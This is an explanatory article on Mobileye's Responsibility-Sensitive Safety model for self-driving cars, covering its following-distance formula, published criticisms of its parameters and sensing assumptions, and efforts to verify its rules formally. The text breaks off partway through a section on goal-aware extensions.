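# Criticism and Formal Verification of the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety Model for Self-Driving Cars

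## What RSS claims and what it assumes

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a mathematical model of careful driving for self-driving cars. It consists of rules about distance, speed and braking, and proofs that a car that obeys the rules will not cause a crash. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a paper they later revised. According to Mobileye, a Chinese industry alliance has since approved a standard for automated vehicles' decisions based on RSS.

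RSS is a theory of planning, the part of a self-driving system that chooses the next move. Engineers commonly separate planning from sensing, which works out what is on the road, and from acting, which carries out the chosen move.

### Why the authors wanted a proof

No car can be guaranteed never to crash, because it cannot always prevent other cars from hitting it. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by traffic, cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it, and the only way to avoid being in that position is not to drive.

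The usual fallback is to show statistically, over a great many miles of driving, that the car crashes less often than people do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one death per million hours of driving. They thought society would not accept machines that did only somewhat better, so they set a target a thousand times lower. That target, one death per billion hours, came from airbags and aviation standards. Demonstrating such a rate by driving would take on the order of a billion hours, or roughly thirty billion miles.

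Shorter tests can mislead badly. Suppose a system causes one death per hundred million hours, ten times the acceptable rate, and is tested for a hundred million hours. The RSS paper proves that the chance of seeing no deaths is at least 13 per cent (the exact figure is nearer 37). Testing must also start again after every change to the planning software, because other drivers may react differently to the new system. The paper argues that simulation does not solve this problem, because somebody must first show that the simulated drivers react as real ones would to a manoeuvre no car has yet tried.

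The one-in-a-billion figure was a judgement about what the public would tolerate, and two of the three RSS authors have since proposed a different standard. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) require the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do. They also require it to eliminate "unreasonable risk", and the provider to be open about where it sets the boundary between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

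### The planning claim and the sensing claim

The 2017 paper makes two claims about planning: a car that obeys RSS may be in a crash but will never cause one, and there will be no crashes if all road users obey RSS.

The first promise is partly true by definition. In RSS, a road user is responsible for a collision if it failed to respond properly to the dangerous situation that came before, so a car that obeys the rules cannot be responsible in that sense. The second promise has more mathematical substance, because it implies that when two cars collide in plain view of each other, at least one of them broke a rule. Whether "responsible" then carries its everyday meaning depends on how well the rules match ordinary judgement. In RSS this match is called soundness. A model could be sound if it held the self-driving car responsible for everything, so RSS also requires usefulness, meaning that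 a car can obey the rules and still keep up with normal traffic.

RSS is explicitly intended to formalise common sense, not the law. If another driver runs a red light and the self-driving car has time to stop, it must do so, even if its own light is green. If it drives on, it shares responsibility for any resulting crash.

All of this presupposes that the car knows where everything is. Sensing errors get a separate treatment in the paper, and the claim there is about probability. The authors propose three sensing subsystems, built on different technologies, that vote on whether the present situation is dangerous. If each one misses a danger with probability at most *p*, and raises a false alarm with probability at most *p*, then the chance that the majority makes either mistake is at most

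$$6\,c\,p^2 ,$$

where *c* measures how far the subsystems' errors depart from independence. With fully independent errors *c* is 1, and an error rate of one in 100,000 hours for each subsystem brings the total below one in a billion. Engineers can check a rate of one in 100,000 with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of a billion.

The benefit of voting depends on *c*. If the subsystems always failed together, *c* would be 100,000 in this example and there would be no benefit. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues for near-independence from the physics of the sensors. Radar works in bad weather but has trouble with stray metal objects, and the reverse is true of cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), but the camera will tend to miss things and the lidar to report things that are not there. This argument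 is plausible, but it is not a measurement of how often the subsystems fail together.

Mobileye still makes separate claims about perception and planning. It argues that perception has a ground truth, so engineers can count the errors and make them rare. For planning, the company sets a goal of "zero events", which RSS is meant to achieve. Meeting that goal would not rule out every crash. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if a car's sensors fail to detect the vehicle ahead, nothing guarantees that the car will keep its distance. The 2017 paper concedes this and adds that hardware failures and software bugs can also lead a car with a provably safe plan to cause a crash.

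### Five principles, and rules that a car can check

The rules start from five informal duties of care, the responsibility principles:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly. A car that changes lanes must leave the others enough room to react.
3. Treat right of way as something that others give, not something to take.
4. Be careful where visibility is poor, for instance near a school at drop-off time.
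5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another, even if that means crossing a lane line.

The fifth rule applies mostly when someone else has already misbehaved. The car must then swerve or brake to avoid a crash if it can do so without breaching its duties towards anyone else.

Ichiro Hasuo (2022), a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, compares the principles to a contract in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the model for logicians and software scientists. Each driver must follow the principles and may count on the others to do the same. The proof of safety depends on that assumption about other drivers, because without some limit on what they do, a car on a crowded motorway cannot guarantee that it will avoid a collision.

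A word like "recklessly" is too vague to use in a proof, so the principles have to be turned into an RSS rule for each type of traffic situation. In Hasuo's terms, a rule consists of a safety condition and a proper response (the names vary from paper to paper). The safety condition is a test on current positions and speeds. The proper response is a manoeuvre, usually braking, that the car must carry out once the condition is about to fail. Whoever writes the rule has to show that if the condition holds when the car starts the proper response, no collision will follow.

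Given such a rule, the car does not need to look far ahead. Suppose it starts in a state that meets the safety condition. There is no collision while the condition holds. When the condition is about to fail, the car begins the proper response, which avoids a collision because the condition still holds at that instant. Either the gap becomes safe again and the same reasoning applies again, for as long as the journey lasts, or the car stops. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this inductive argument to address their worry about a "butterfly effect", in which an innocent-looking action leads to disaster much later.

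The planner applies the test to each nearby car separately. On an ordinary multi-lane road, the responses to different cars cannot conflict, because the proper response is always to brake along the self-driving car's own lane or to stop drifting across it, never to steer away from a particular vehicle.

### The following distance

The best-known rule concerns a following car and a lead car in one lane. Its safety condition is that the gap between them exceeds

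$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \rho\,v_r + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}\right), \qquad u = v_r + a\rho .$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed of the following (rear) car, $v_f$ is the speed of the lead (front) car, and $\rho$ is the response time, the delay before the following car begins to brake. During that delay the following car accelerates at no more than $a$, and $u$ is the speed it reaches if it accelerates at $a$ throughout. It then brakes at no less than $b$, and the lead car is expected to brake at no more than $B$. If the sum is negative, the required gap is zero.

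In one example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with a response time of 0.3 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking at 4 m/s² for the following car and 8 m/s² for the lead car. Hasuo gives these parameter values, which come from a study by Xu, Wang and Wu that calibrated RSS on recordings of everyday driving.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho\,v_r$ | distance the following car covers at its present speed before it brakes | 7.5 m |
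| $a\rho^2/2$ | extra distance if it happens to be speeding up during the delay | 0.09 m |
| $u^2/2b$ | distance it then needs to stop, from 25.6 m/s | 81.92 m |
| $v_f^2/2B$ | distance the lead car covers in its hardest stop (subtract) | 39.06 m |

The result is about 50.4 metres. The formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions. A short proof shows that this is enough, because in the worst case the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

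At 25 m/s, a car covers 50.4 metres in almost exactly two seconds, the gap learner drivers are taught to keep. Most of that distance comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If the following car were also sure to brake at 8 m/s², the required gap would shrink to about 9.5 metres.

The literature is inconsistent about what the lower rate, $b$, means. In the original definition, the following car brakes "by at least" $b$, so the proof still covers a car that brakes harder. Hasuo and *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) instead describe $b$ as the maximum comfortable braking rate. Both readings give the same arithmetic if the car does brake at the comfortable maximum. But the proof requires the car to brake at $b$ or harder, and on ice a car may be unable to reach even a deceleration that its passengers would hardly notice.

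The upper rate is an assumption about how hard the lead car can brake. Hasuo gives the example of a comet that strikes the lead car and stops it instantly, which the assumption excludes. The following car would then hit the lead car but would not be responsible under RSS.

### Crossings, hidden road users and pedestrians

Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so RSS also defines a sideways safe distance. The calculation assumes that both cars drift towards each other for the response time and then brake sideways, and it requires a small margin to remain between them. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that has closed in from behind must brake, and a car that has drifted towards its neighbour must stop drifting.

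RSS describes junctions in terms of routes, some of which have priority. A car on the minor route must be able to stop before it enters the major one, and as long as it can, the car with priority may drive on normally. A green light only gives a car priority, so if another car is stuck in the junction and there is room to stop, the car with the green light must brake.

Hidden road users are harder to deal with, because a car that assumed every spot out of sight held a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed could never pull out past a building at a corner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore let the planner rule out certain "unreasonable" situations, such as hidden vehicles above some speed limit, or a lead car that is driving improperly. They justify the second exemption by noting that a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, yet motorway drivers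 often follow more closely than that, trusting that no stationary vehicle stands just beyond the car ahead.

The RSS paper acknowledges that this exemption can leave nobody clearly responsible for a crash. Suppose the lead car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car, and the following car, boxed in, hits the stationary car. The following car was entitled to its assumption, and the lead car broke a rule but was not in the collision. The paper proves that such a crash cannot happen if everyone, including the lead car, obeys the rules.

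RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians, with different numbers. On a residential street, where pedestrians have priority, a delay of half a second and an acceleration of 2 m/s² give a standing pedestrian a 50-centimetre zone that the car must be able to stay out of. On roads where cars have priority, the planner may assume that people on the pavement will stay there. If one of them steps out too late for the car to stop, the car is not responsible, and it had no duty to slow down beforehand.

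### The numbers RSS leaves open

A car can't apply any of these rules until someone sets their parameters. The following distance needs four, and the other rules add sideways accelerations, a sideways margin, speed limits for hidden vehicles and the assumed movements of pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators. They suggest that a computer could have a shorter response time and a higher guaranteed braking rate than a human driver, and that wet or icy roads could have their own values.

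Mobileye presents setting the parameters as a choice between safety and usefulness that society has to make. On a residential road with parked cars on both sides, the safest car would crawl in case a child appeared on a fast electric bike, and would block the street. No human drives like that. The proofs don't help with the choice, because they hold for permissive values as well as cautious ones. It is also unclear whether one set of values could work everywhere. *VLM-CASE* (2026), a paper on adapting the parameters while the car is driving, cites calibration studies in which values that matched average human behaviour could be too lax for bad conditions and too cautious for good ones.

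## The following-distance formula tested against real roads

Differences among cars and roads make the parameters harder to choose. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) checked the following-distance formula and then examined how much its inputs vary in real driving. Philip Koopman is a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, and he and Beth Osyk wrote the paper at Edge Case Research, a company in Pittsburgh. Jack Weast worked for Intel, which then owned Mobileye. His slides from the same year, *Developer perspective* (Weast, 2019), also list him as Mobileye's vice president for automated vehicle standards. Intel funded the study, so it is best read as a commissioned review. If anything, the funding makes the study's criticisms more believable and its proposed remedy slightly less believable.

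### A crash in the middle of braking

The original formula compares only the two cars' stopping positions, so it can miss a crash that happens earlier. If the following car has stronger brakes, it can hit the lead car while both are still moving, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the lead car's.

Suppose a following car is travelling at 30 m/s behind a lead car at 20 m/s. When the lead car starts braking at 3 m/s², the following car holds its speed for a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 8 m/s². The following car needs 71.25 metres to stop and the lead car needs 66.67, so the original formula gives a gap of about 4.6 metres. With that gap, the following car would hit the lead car after 0.43 seconds, before its own brakes came on.

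Koopman and colleagues therefore look for the moment when the cars are closest. During the response time the gap shrinks by $(v_r - v_f)\rho + (a+B)\rho^2/2$, which is 5.4 metres here. By then the following car is faster than the lead car by

$$w = (v_r - v_f) + (a + B)\rho ,$$

or 11.5 m/s. Once it brakes, it loses this advantage at a rate of $b - B$, so the speeds match after another 2.3 seconds, with both cars travelling at 11.6 m/s. The gap has shrunk by a further 13.2 metres, and from then on it grows. The corrected requirement is

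$$d = \max\left(d_{\min},\; (v_r - v_f)\rho + \frac{(a+B)\rho^2}{2} + \frac{w^2}{2(b-B)}\right),$$

which gives about 18.6 metres. The second expression applies only if the following car brakes harder ($b > B$) and is still the faster car when it starts to brake ($w > 0$). It also needs both cars to be moving when their speeds match, a condition the paper leaves out. If the lead car has already stopped by then, the original formula is enough and the new one can give a needlessly large gap.

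Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume in the original proof that $b$ is smaller than $B$, and the proof is correct under that assumption. The formula then also covers a lead car whose brakes are worse than expected, since gentler braking in front leaves more room. In the example, a planner using 8 m/s² as the lead car's maximum braking rate would keep about 46 metres. The error appears only when someone assigns the lead car a lower braking rate than the following car, perhaps because the lead vehicle is a heavy lorry.

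Mobileye's follow-up paper, *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), had already defined the safe distance in a way that excludes the mid-braking crash. It lets each car have any braking profile, meaning any pattern of slowing down, and calls a gap safe if both cars then stop without colliding. But the formula it derives from this definition still compares only stopping distances. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for generating difficult test situations, has since adopted the correction, using the larger of the two distances with the response time set to zero.

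The correction matters much more when the following car is approaching fast than when both cars start at the same speed. When both start at 25 m/s, the distances that Koopman and colleagues calculate never exceed nine metres in the cases where the new expression applies.

### Grip, gradients and worn brakes

Algebra can repair the missing case, but it can't remove uncertainty from the formula's inputs. The formula needs a braking rate for each car, and that rate depends on the road as well as the car. Friction limits how hard the tyres can push against the road, and on a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes. A 5 per cent gradient takes away about 0.05 g of braking (1 g is 9.8 m/s²). That makes little difference if a car can brake at 0.7 g, but a car that can manage only 0.05 g on ice won't stop at all. Turning also uses grip. Braking and turning forces combine like the two shorter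 sides of a right-angled triangle, so a car with 0.5 g of total grip that uses 0.4 g for turning has 0.3 g left for braking.

The following car may lack data on the state of its own brakes, which can overheat, wear down or get wet in a puddle. It has even less data on the lead car, whose owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres. How hard the lead car stops can even depend on the strength of its driver's leg. Weather reports help only a little, since braking distance depends on the patch of road under each tyre. In snow, the lead car may brake on a cleared track while the following car, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice.

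Koopman and colleagues quantified the effect. The distances below assume that both cars travel at 25 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, the following car may accelerate at 0.3 g before it brakes, and the lead car brakes at 0.7–1.0 g. Each distance is for the worst combination within the ranges.

| Braking rate of the following car | Required gap |
|---|---|
| 1 g or more | 16.7 m |
| 0.6–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
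| 0.5–0.6 g | 52.4 m |
| 0.4–0.5 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1–0.3 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 695.3 m |

No single value of $b$ would work across this range, because a gap of 695 metres would be impractical in summer traffic and a gap of 40 metres would be too short to stop in time on ice.

Even with perfect measurements, events on the road can break the assumptions behind the proof. The paper lists several:

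- The lead car slides backwards on an icy hill.
- The lead car stops faster than brakes would allow, for instance because it hits a fallen boulder.
- The road suddenly loses grip, through flash ice or a spilled cargo (a lorryload of slime eels is the real example).
- The following car's brakes fade, get wet or fail during the stop.
- Another vehicle cuts in too close, or the lead car swerves away and reveals a much slower one.

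These cases do not all count equally against RSS. Its rule for cars moving towards each other generally covers the backward slide. The boulder is like the comet in the previous section, and the following car is not responsible for it. Brake fade is a more serious problem because it occurs in the car whose safety the proof is supposed to establish.

### Micro-ODDs

A self-driving car's operational design domain, or ODD, is the range of roads, weather and traffic it is designed for. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into many small pieces, which they call micro-ODDs. One might cover flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another any hill with patches of ice. Each has fixed limits on quantities such as grip and slope, so engineers can calculate the worst case within those limits and prove that the corresponding following distance is safe. They can also reproduce that worst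 case on a test track.

The car switches from one micro-ODD to another when it estimates that conditions have changed. If it is forced outside all of them, it goes into a defensive mode, usually by stopping. Micro-ODDs are meant to improve permissiveness, which is how freely a car can drive without breaking its safety rules. A new one is therefore worth defining only if it allows a much shorter gap in a common situation and the car can tell when it applies. The car might have to test its brakes occasionally to find out.

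The car can choose a micro-ODD based on expectations as well as measurements. A ball rolling into the street is a reason to expect a child behind it. Near freezing, the car can switch to an icy-road setting before it reaches a bridge, even if no ice is visible. It can also consider messages from other vehicles without treating them as fact. Koopman and colleagues compare this to Bayesian reasoning, in which evidence raises or lowers a prior belief, but they leave the mathematics to future work.

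They anticipate the objection that this only moves the uncertainty. They answer that it separates what engineers can prove, which is safety within a micro-ODD, from what remains a matter of probability, which is whether the car has chosen the right one. This makes it clearer where engineers should look for errors. But the uncertainty now lies in the car's choice, and a wrong choice can be very dangerous. A car that keeps a distance of 40.5 metres because it has classified the road as dry may need 695.3 metres if the road is icy.

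Crossing from one micro-ODD to the next is also a problem, even when the car chooses the right one. The original safety argument works because the car begins to brake while its gap is still sufficient. If the required gap jumps from 40 metres to nearly 700 when the wheels reach ice, the car is already too close, and no amount of braking is guaranteed to help. The car has to change its behaviour before it reaches the ice, so the proof depends on forecasting road conditions.

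Micro-ODDs also make the mid-braking correction necessary. Some pair a following car that has good brakes with a lead car that has poor ones, a combination the original proof excludes.

### How much the parameters matter

In the 50.4-metre example from the previous section, raising the following car's guaranteed braking rate from 4 to 6 m/s² cuts the required gap to about 23.1 metres, even though the road is the same.

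Published suggestions for the formula's parameters vary widely. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, written for the company's open-source RSS software, proposes a response time of 1 second for the self-driving car and an acceleration of 3.5 m/s². Its braking rates of 4 and 8 m/s² come from a rule of thumb in German driving schools. It also notes that modern cars can brake at up to 12 m/s², and calls it doubtful that regulators could or should limit braking to less.

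UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane-keeping systems, comes with a related safety model with fixed values. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists them as a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking at 4 m/s² for the following car, 7 m/s² for the lead car and a standstill gap of 2 metres. The model grades risk on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of classifying a gap as safe or dangerous.

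The table applies these values to two cars at 25 m/s. The last column shows how many cars an hour one lane could carry if every car were 5 metres long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Parameters | Required gap | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier example | 50.4 m | 1,620 |
| Same, following car brakes at 6 m/s² | 23.1 m | 3,200 |
| Intel's suggested values | 89.2 m | 960 |
| Same, lead car brakes at 12 m/s² | 102.2 m | 840 |
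| UN Regulation 157 model, distance for no risk | 56.2 m | 1,470 |

This simple arithmetic leaves out lane changes and the way braking spreads through traffic. Mattas and colleagues studied those effects in 2019 by simulating motorway traffic. According to Koopman and colleagues, Mattas's team used the simulation to compare RSS with human drivers under various parameter values.

Intel itself found that its assumption about acceleration could be too strict for city driving. At 50 km/h, with a response time of 2 seconds, allowing for an acceleration of about 4 m/s² raises the required gap from 40 metres to about 80, while German drivers are taught to leave 25. Intel suggests the calculation might exclude acceleration beyond the speed limit.

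Researchers can also choose the formula's values by fitting them to recorded human driving. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) describes an optimisation method that uses both ordinary and dangerous situations, so it doesn't depend on large numbers of recorded crashes. The paper evaluates the result on driving data from Los Angeles. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles, uses a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on motorways and infers acceleration and braking limits from the recent paths of the vehicles around it.

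Values fitted to recorded driving should make a car drive more like the cars around it, but they are hard to reconcile with a proof of safety. The proof needs an upper limit on how hard the lead car might brake. Records of ordinary driving mostly show typical braking, and a driver who has braked gently all morning can still make an emergency stop.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to consider, such as a limit on how hard the lead car brakes, but does not specify values for them.

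### Parameters that change with the road

Recent work lets the car adjust the formula's values as it drives. In *VLM-CASE*, a vision-language model (which interprets images and answers in text) processes the front camera's view every two seconds. It identifies the road surface as dry, wet or snowy, along with the weather, time of day and lighting. The software converts the surface label into a friction value (0.8, 0.4 or 0.2) and limits the assumed braking rate accordingly. Poor visibility adds a further margin that grows with speed. In the 50.4-metre example, the friction value for snow would raise the required gap to about 136 metres, before any visibility margin.

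The researchers tested the system in a driving simulator. In one set of trials, a lead car braked hard to a stop on a dry road, on a wet road in heavy rain at night, or on snow. The adaptive system completed all 54 runs. The same controller with its parameters fixed for good conditions completed 81.5 per cent of its runs, but only half of the runs on snow. It failed mostly by sliding out of its lane, because it braked and steered too hard for the surface, and rarely by failing to stop behind the lead car. The result is good evidence for adapting the controller to the road's grip, but weaker evidence that the following distance had been too short.

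This is close to the micro-ODD idea, and it gives some sense of how often a car might choose wrongly. The model identified the road surface correctly in 99.4 per cent of test images. Those images came from the same simulator and showed three kinds of surface, so real roads should be harder. At 25 m/s, the car also travels 50 metres between checks of the road surface.

The response time can vary as well. Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz (2026), in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services*, consider a car that sends some of its planning to a nearby server over a wireless link. This saves computing power but takes longer, and in the 50.4-metre example each extra tenth of a second adds nearly four metres to the required gap. Their system first checks whether the gap is safe with the slower response time. If it isn't, the system checks again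 using the time needed to switch back to the car's own computer and respond from there. If the gap is long enough for that, the car prepares to switch. If not, it switches at once and brakes. They tested the system in simulation and in a test car.

### Sensors and software

These distances all assume that the car knows where the other vehicle is. To handle sensing errors, Mobileye planned to rely on separate subsystems that rarely fail together. Soon after the RSS paper appeared, Yoshida (2017) asked two academics about this plan in *Experts Weigh in on Mobileye's AV Safety Model*. Koopman found it hard to believe that lidar and radar failures would be as independent as the RSS paper assumed. He wanted somebody to demonstrate that independence in practice, though he praised the company for stating its assumptions openly.

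With three subsystems that each fail once in 100,000 hours, the bound from the previous section is $6c$ in ten billion. The target of one in a billion is therefore met only if $c$ is below about 1.7, which means that a failure in one subsystem raises the chance of a failure in another by no more than about two thirds. Checking this would take a large collection of failures, to see how often a second subsystem failed at the same time. But 100,000 hours of recordings, which is enough to check each subsystem separately, would contain only about one failure per subsystem, far too few to check their independence.

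The analyst Sam Abuelsamid told Ars Technica (*Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars—but there's a problem*) that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail. A bug in the software that combines the sensors could defeat all of them at once.

In comments to Yoshida, Missy Cummings, then at Duke University, questioned whether software bugs would be rare enough to meet the one-in-a-billion target. She pointed to the car industry's history of recalls over faulty software.

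Mobileye's later estimate was far more modest, although it was for driver assistance, not fully self-driving cars. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues said it was reasonable to expect hardware faults, sensing errors and bugs in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations. They gave no data for the figure and said a one-in-100 failure rate would be unacceptable in a self-driving car.

A different approach is to build doubt about the sensors into the rules. Salay, Weast and colleagues proposed this in 2020 as PURSS (Perceptual Uncertainty-Aware RSS). *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that the car keeps a set of possible pictures of its surroundings, which contains the true one with a stated level of confidence. The car may take only actions that RSS would allow in every picture. For example, if the required gap is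 50.4 metres and the sensors put the lead car between 49 and 55 metres away, the car must act as if the gap were 49 metres, which is too short.

In *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022) choose a risk threshold and make the safety distance large enough that the probability of its being too short stays below that threshold. Koopman and colleagues had avoided putting probabilities into the RSS equations because they thought it could destroy much of the benefit of having a proof.

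PURSS keeps the proof only when the set of possible pictures includes the true one. It can handle a lead vehicle that is a few metres closer than it seems or that might be a motorcycle. It does not help with a vehicle the sensors miss completely, because none of the possible pictures includes it.

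## Proving RSS rules with formal logic

A safety proof can contain a mistake even when the sensors are perfect and the parameters are well chosen. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote their proof in ordinary mathematics, one traffic situation at a time. A reader can easily overlook an assumption in such a proof, as the mid-braking crash showed. Formal verification is stricter because researchers write the rules, the cars' motion and the argument in a language exact enough for software to check every step.

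### Stating the rules exactly

In an early attempt, *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (Roohi, Kaur and colleagues, 2018) turned the 2017 rules for cars on a straight road into exact definitions and posed five problems. The three main problems were whether cars that all follow the rules can ever collide, whether it is possible to follow the rules at all, and whether every crash has at least one responsible party. The other two were whether the answers to the first two still hold when there are small errors in the cars' measured positions.

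They then compared nine programs that verify such systems automatically. None could even express the problems. Some handled only simple kinds of motion, others covered only a limited period, and none could represent a car that acts on slightly outdated information.

Writing the definitions also exposed faults in the rules. Taken literally, the 2017 wording meant that if a following car braked to a stop in a dangerous situation, it could never move forward again. A lead car that had stopped could drive off but could never slow down afterwards.

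Another fault is that the original model gives a car time to respond to danger but assumes that it knows every position and speed instantly. Roohi and colleagues argued informally that cars using delayed readings would crash, and they did not see how to repair the rule. An obvious remedy is to count the sensing delay as part of the response time. In the 50.4-metre example, adding a 0.3-second sensing delay to the 0.3-second response time would raise the required gap to about 62 metres. A full proof would still have to account for readings of the two cars taken at different moments.

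Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, tested the wording of the responsibility principles instead of the formulas. They used deontic logic, which deals with what an agent ought to do. Ordinary logics of necessity suit duties poorly because whatever is necessary is also true, but drivers sometimes break their duties. Two of the five principles, on poor visibility and on avoiding a crash where possible, were too vague to translate into the logic.

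The principle that right of way is given, not taken, does not require anyone to give way, so traffic could come to a standstill. A natural translation into logic is that a car must either stay out of the junction or have everyone's permission to enter. But if the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stay out, this rule leaves it with a duty to make everyone else give way. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas replaced it with a duty on each car not to proceed without right of way, and a duty on the drivers as a group to give right of way to somebody.

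Their main objection is that RSS checks the self-driving car against each other vehicle but ignores crashes between two other vehicles. For example, a car that brakes repeatedly could make the car behind it do the same, until a third car hits the second. In their logic, failing to refrain from something is the same as doing it, so they conclude that RSS allows a car to facilitate such crashes. The formal argument is weaker than the example. In this logic, a car brings about an outcome only if its action guarantees it whatever the others do, and repeated braking doesn't guarantee a crash further back. The example still shows a gap in RSS, which has no rule covering the second and third cars.

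### What a rule has to prove

Hasuo's 2022 introduction to RSS sets two requirements for an RSS rule. The first is safety, which means the proper response is guaranteed to avoid a collision. The second is responsibility, which means the car must follow the responsibility principles while carrying out that response.

The second requirement keeps the proofs for other cars valid. A car that swerves sharply into the next lane to avoid the vehicle ahead might escape a collision, but it would break the assumption about other drivers on which the proof for the car in that lane depends.

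Only the safety requirement can be a theorem in the strict sense, because RSS's five principles are informal. For the following-distance rule, Hasuo argues that two of the principles (don't hit the car in front, and avoid a crash if you can) follow from the safety proof. The other three don't apply to two cars in a single lane.

In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), Haydon, Bondu and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that everyone obeys the rules, because a control system can enforce them on an automated car, while law and custom hold pedestrians to milder ones. The assumption is less convincing for human drivers, and Hasuo accepts that they will sometimes break the rules and that crashes will still happen.

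### The following-distance proof, step by step

The proof starts from the formula's worst case, in which the following car accelerates at $a$ throughout the response time and then brakes at $b$, while the lead car brakes at $B$ from the start.

The closing speed is the following car's speed minus the lead car's. The gap grows while it is negative and shrinks while it is positive. During the response time, the closing speed rises at a rate of $a + B$. Once both cars are braking, it still rises, at a rate of $B - b$, because the proof assumes that $b$ is smaller than $B$. If the lead car stops first, the following car cannot be slower than it, so the closing speed cannot be negative. The closing speed can therefore go from negative to positive but not back, which leaves four patterns. The table gives an example of each, with the same parameters as the 50.4-metre example.

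| Following car | Lead car | Following car's speed compared with the lead car's | When the gap is smallest | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m/s | 20 m/s | higher throughout | when the following car stops | 64.5 m |
| 25 m/s | 27 m/s | lower at first, higher before it starts to brake | at the start or when the following car stops | 43.9 m |
| 25 m/s | 30 m/s | lower at first, higher only once it is braking | at the start or when the following car stops | 33.3 m |
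| 10 m/s | 25 m/s | lower throughout | at the start | 0 m |

In every pattern, the gap is smallest at the beginning or the end, so the cars do not collide if they start apart and the following car stops short of the lead car. The assumption about braking rates rules out a crash partway through braking.

Hasuo noted in 2022 that nobody had written such proofs in a form a machine could check, and recommended theorem provers that let a person guide the argument. One of these is KeYmaera X, which is designed for systems that combine digital control with physical motion. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used it to prove the rules for two cars travelling in the same direction and for two cars driving towards each other.

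The person's main contribution to such a proof is an invariant, a property that stays true at every step. For the following-distance rule it is

$$x_r + \frac{v_r^2}{2b} \;\le\; x_f + \frac{v_f^2}{2B},$$

where $x_r$ and $x_f$ are the positions of the following and lead cars. In words, the following car can always stop short of the point where the lead car would stop. The software then checks that no permitted action breaks this property.

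Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the required distance is the shortest safe one, because with any smaller gap some behaviour that the rules allow leads to a collision. Engineers who want a shorter gap must therefore change the parameters or the assumptions. The same-direction proof again assumes that $b$ is smaller than $B$, so the machine check confirms the original theorem but does not extend it to the mid-braking case.

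The proofs cover motion along the lane but not across it. A car must stop before it can reverse, so the proof can treat forward and backward motion separately. A car can drift left and then right without a pause, so the same argument doesn't apply to sideways motion. Strauss and Mitsch left this case to future work.

They also translated simple controllers from the proved model into Python and proved that the translation preserves safety, although this proof ignores rounding in the computer's arithmetic. A monitor derived from the model can check other controllers as they run. In one simulation, a faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step after it should have started its proper response, and the cars collided. The monitor raised the alarm at the moment of the mistake, when the proper response would still have prevented the crash.

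### Pulling over safely

A car can avoid every collision and still fail to reach its destination. Suppose a car has to stop at a particular place on the shoulder, perhaps because it is leaving its operational design domain and must hand control to a person. It must first cross another lane, with one vehicle ahead of it in its own lane and two in the other. It could speed up and merge ahead of one of those two, or slow down and merge behind it. If it speeds up too much, it may overshoot the stopping place.

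The original RSS rules don't help with this choice because they make the car respond to each danger as it arises, without planning the whole manoeuvre. The car can keep a safe distance from everyone and still drive past its stopping place because other vehicles never leave it room to change lanes.

In *Goal-Aware RSS for Complex Scenarios via Program Logic*, Hasuo, Eberhart and colleagues (2022) extended RSS so that a rule can guarantee that the car reaches its goal as well as avoiding collisions. They collaborated with the carmaker Mazda and used a research prototype.

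Their proofs use a program logic, a system of rules for proving that a program started in a state meeting one condition ends in a state meeting another. The computer scientist Tony Hoare helped to develop the classic version for ordinary software. The new one, differential Floyd–Hoare logic or dFHL, adds differential equations, which describe continuous motion such as braking. Its basic statement is

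$$\{A\}\;\alpha\;\{B\} : S .$$

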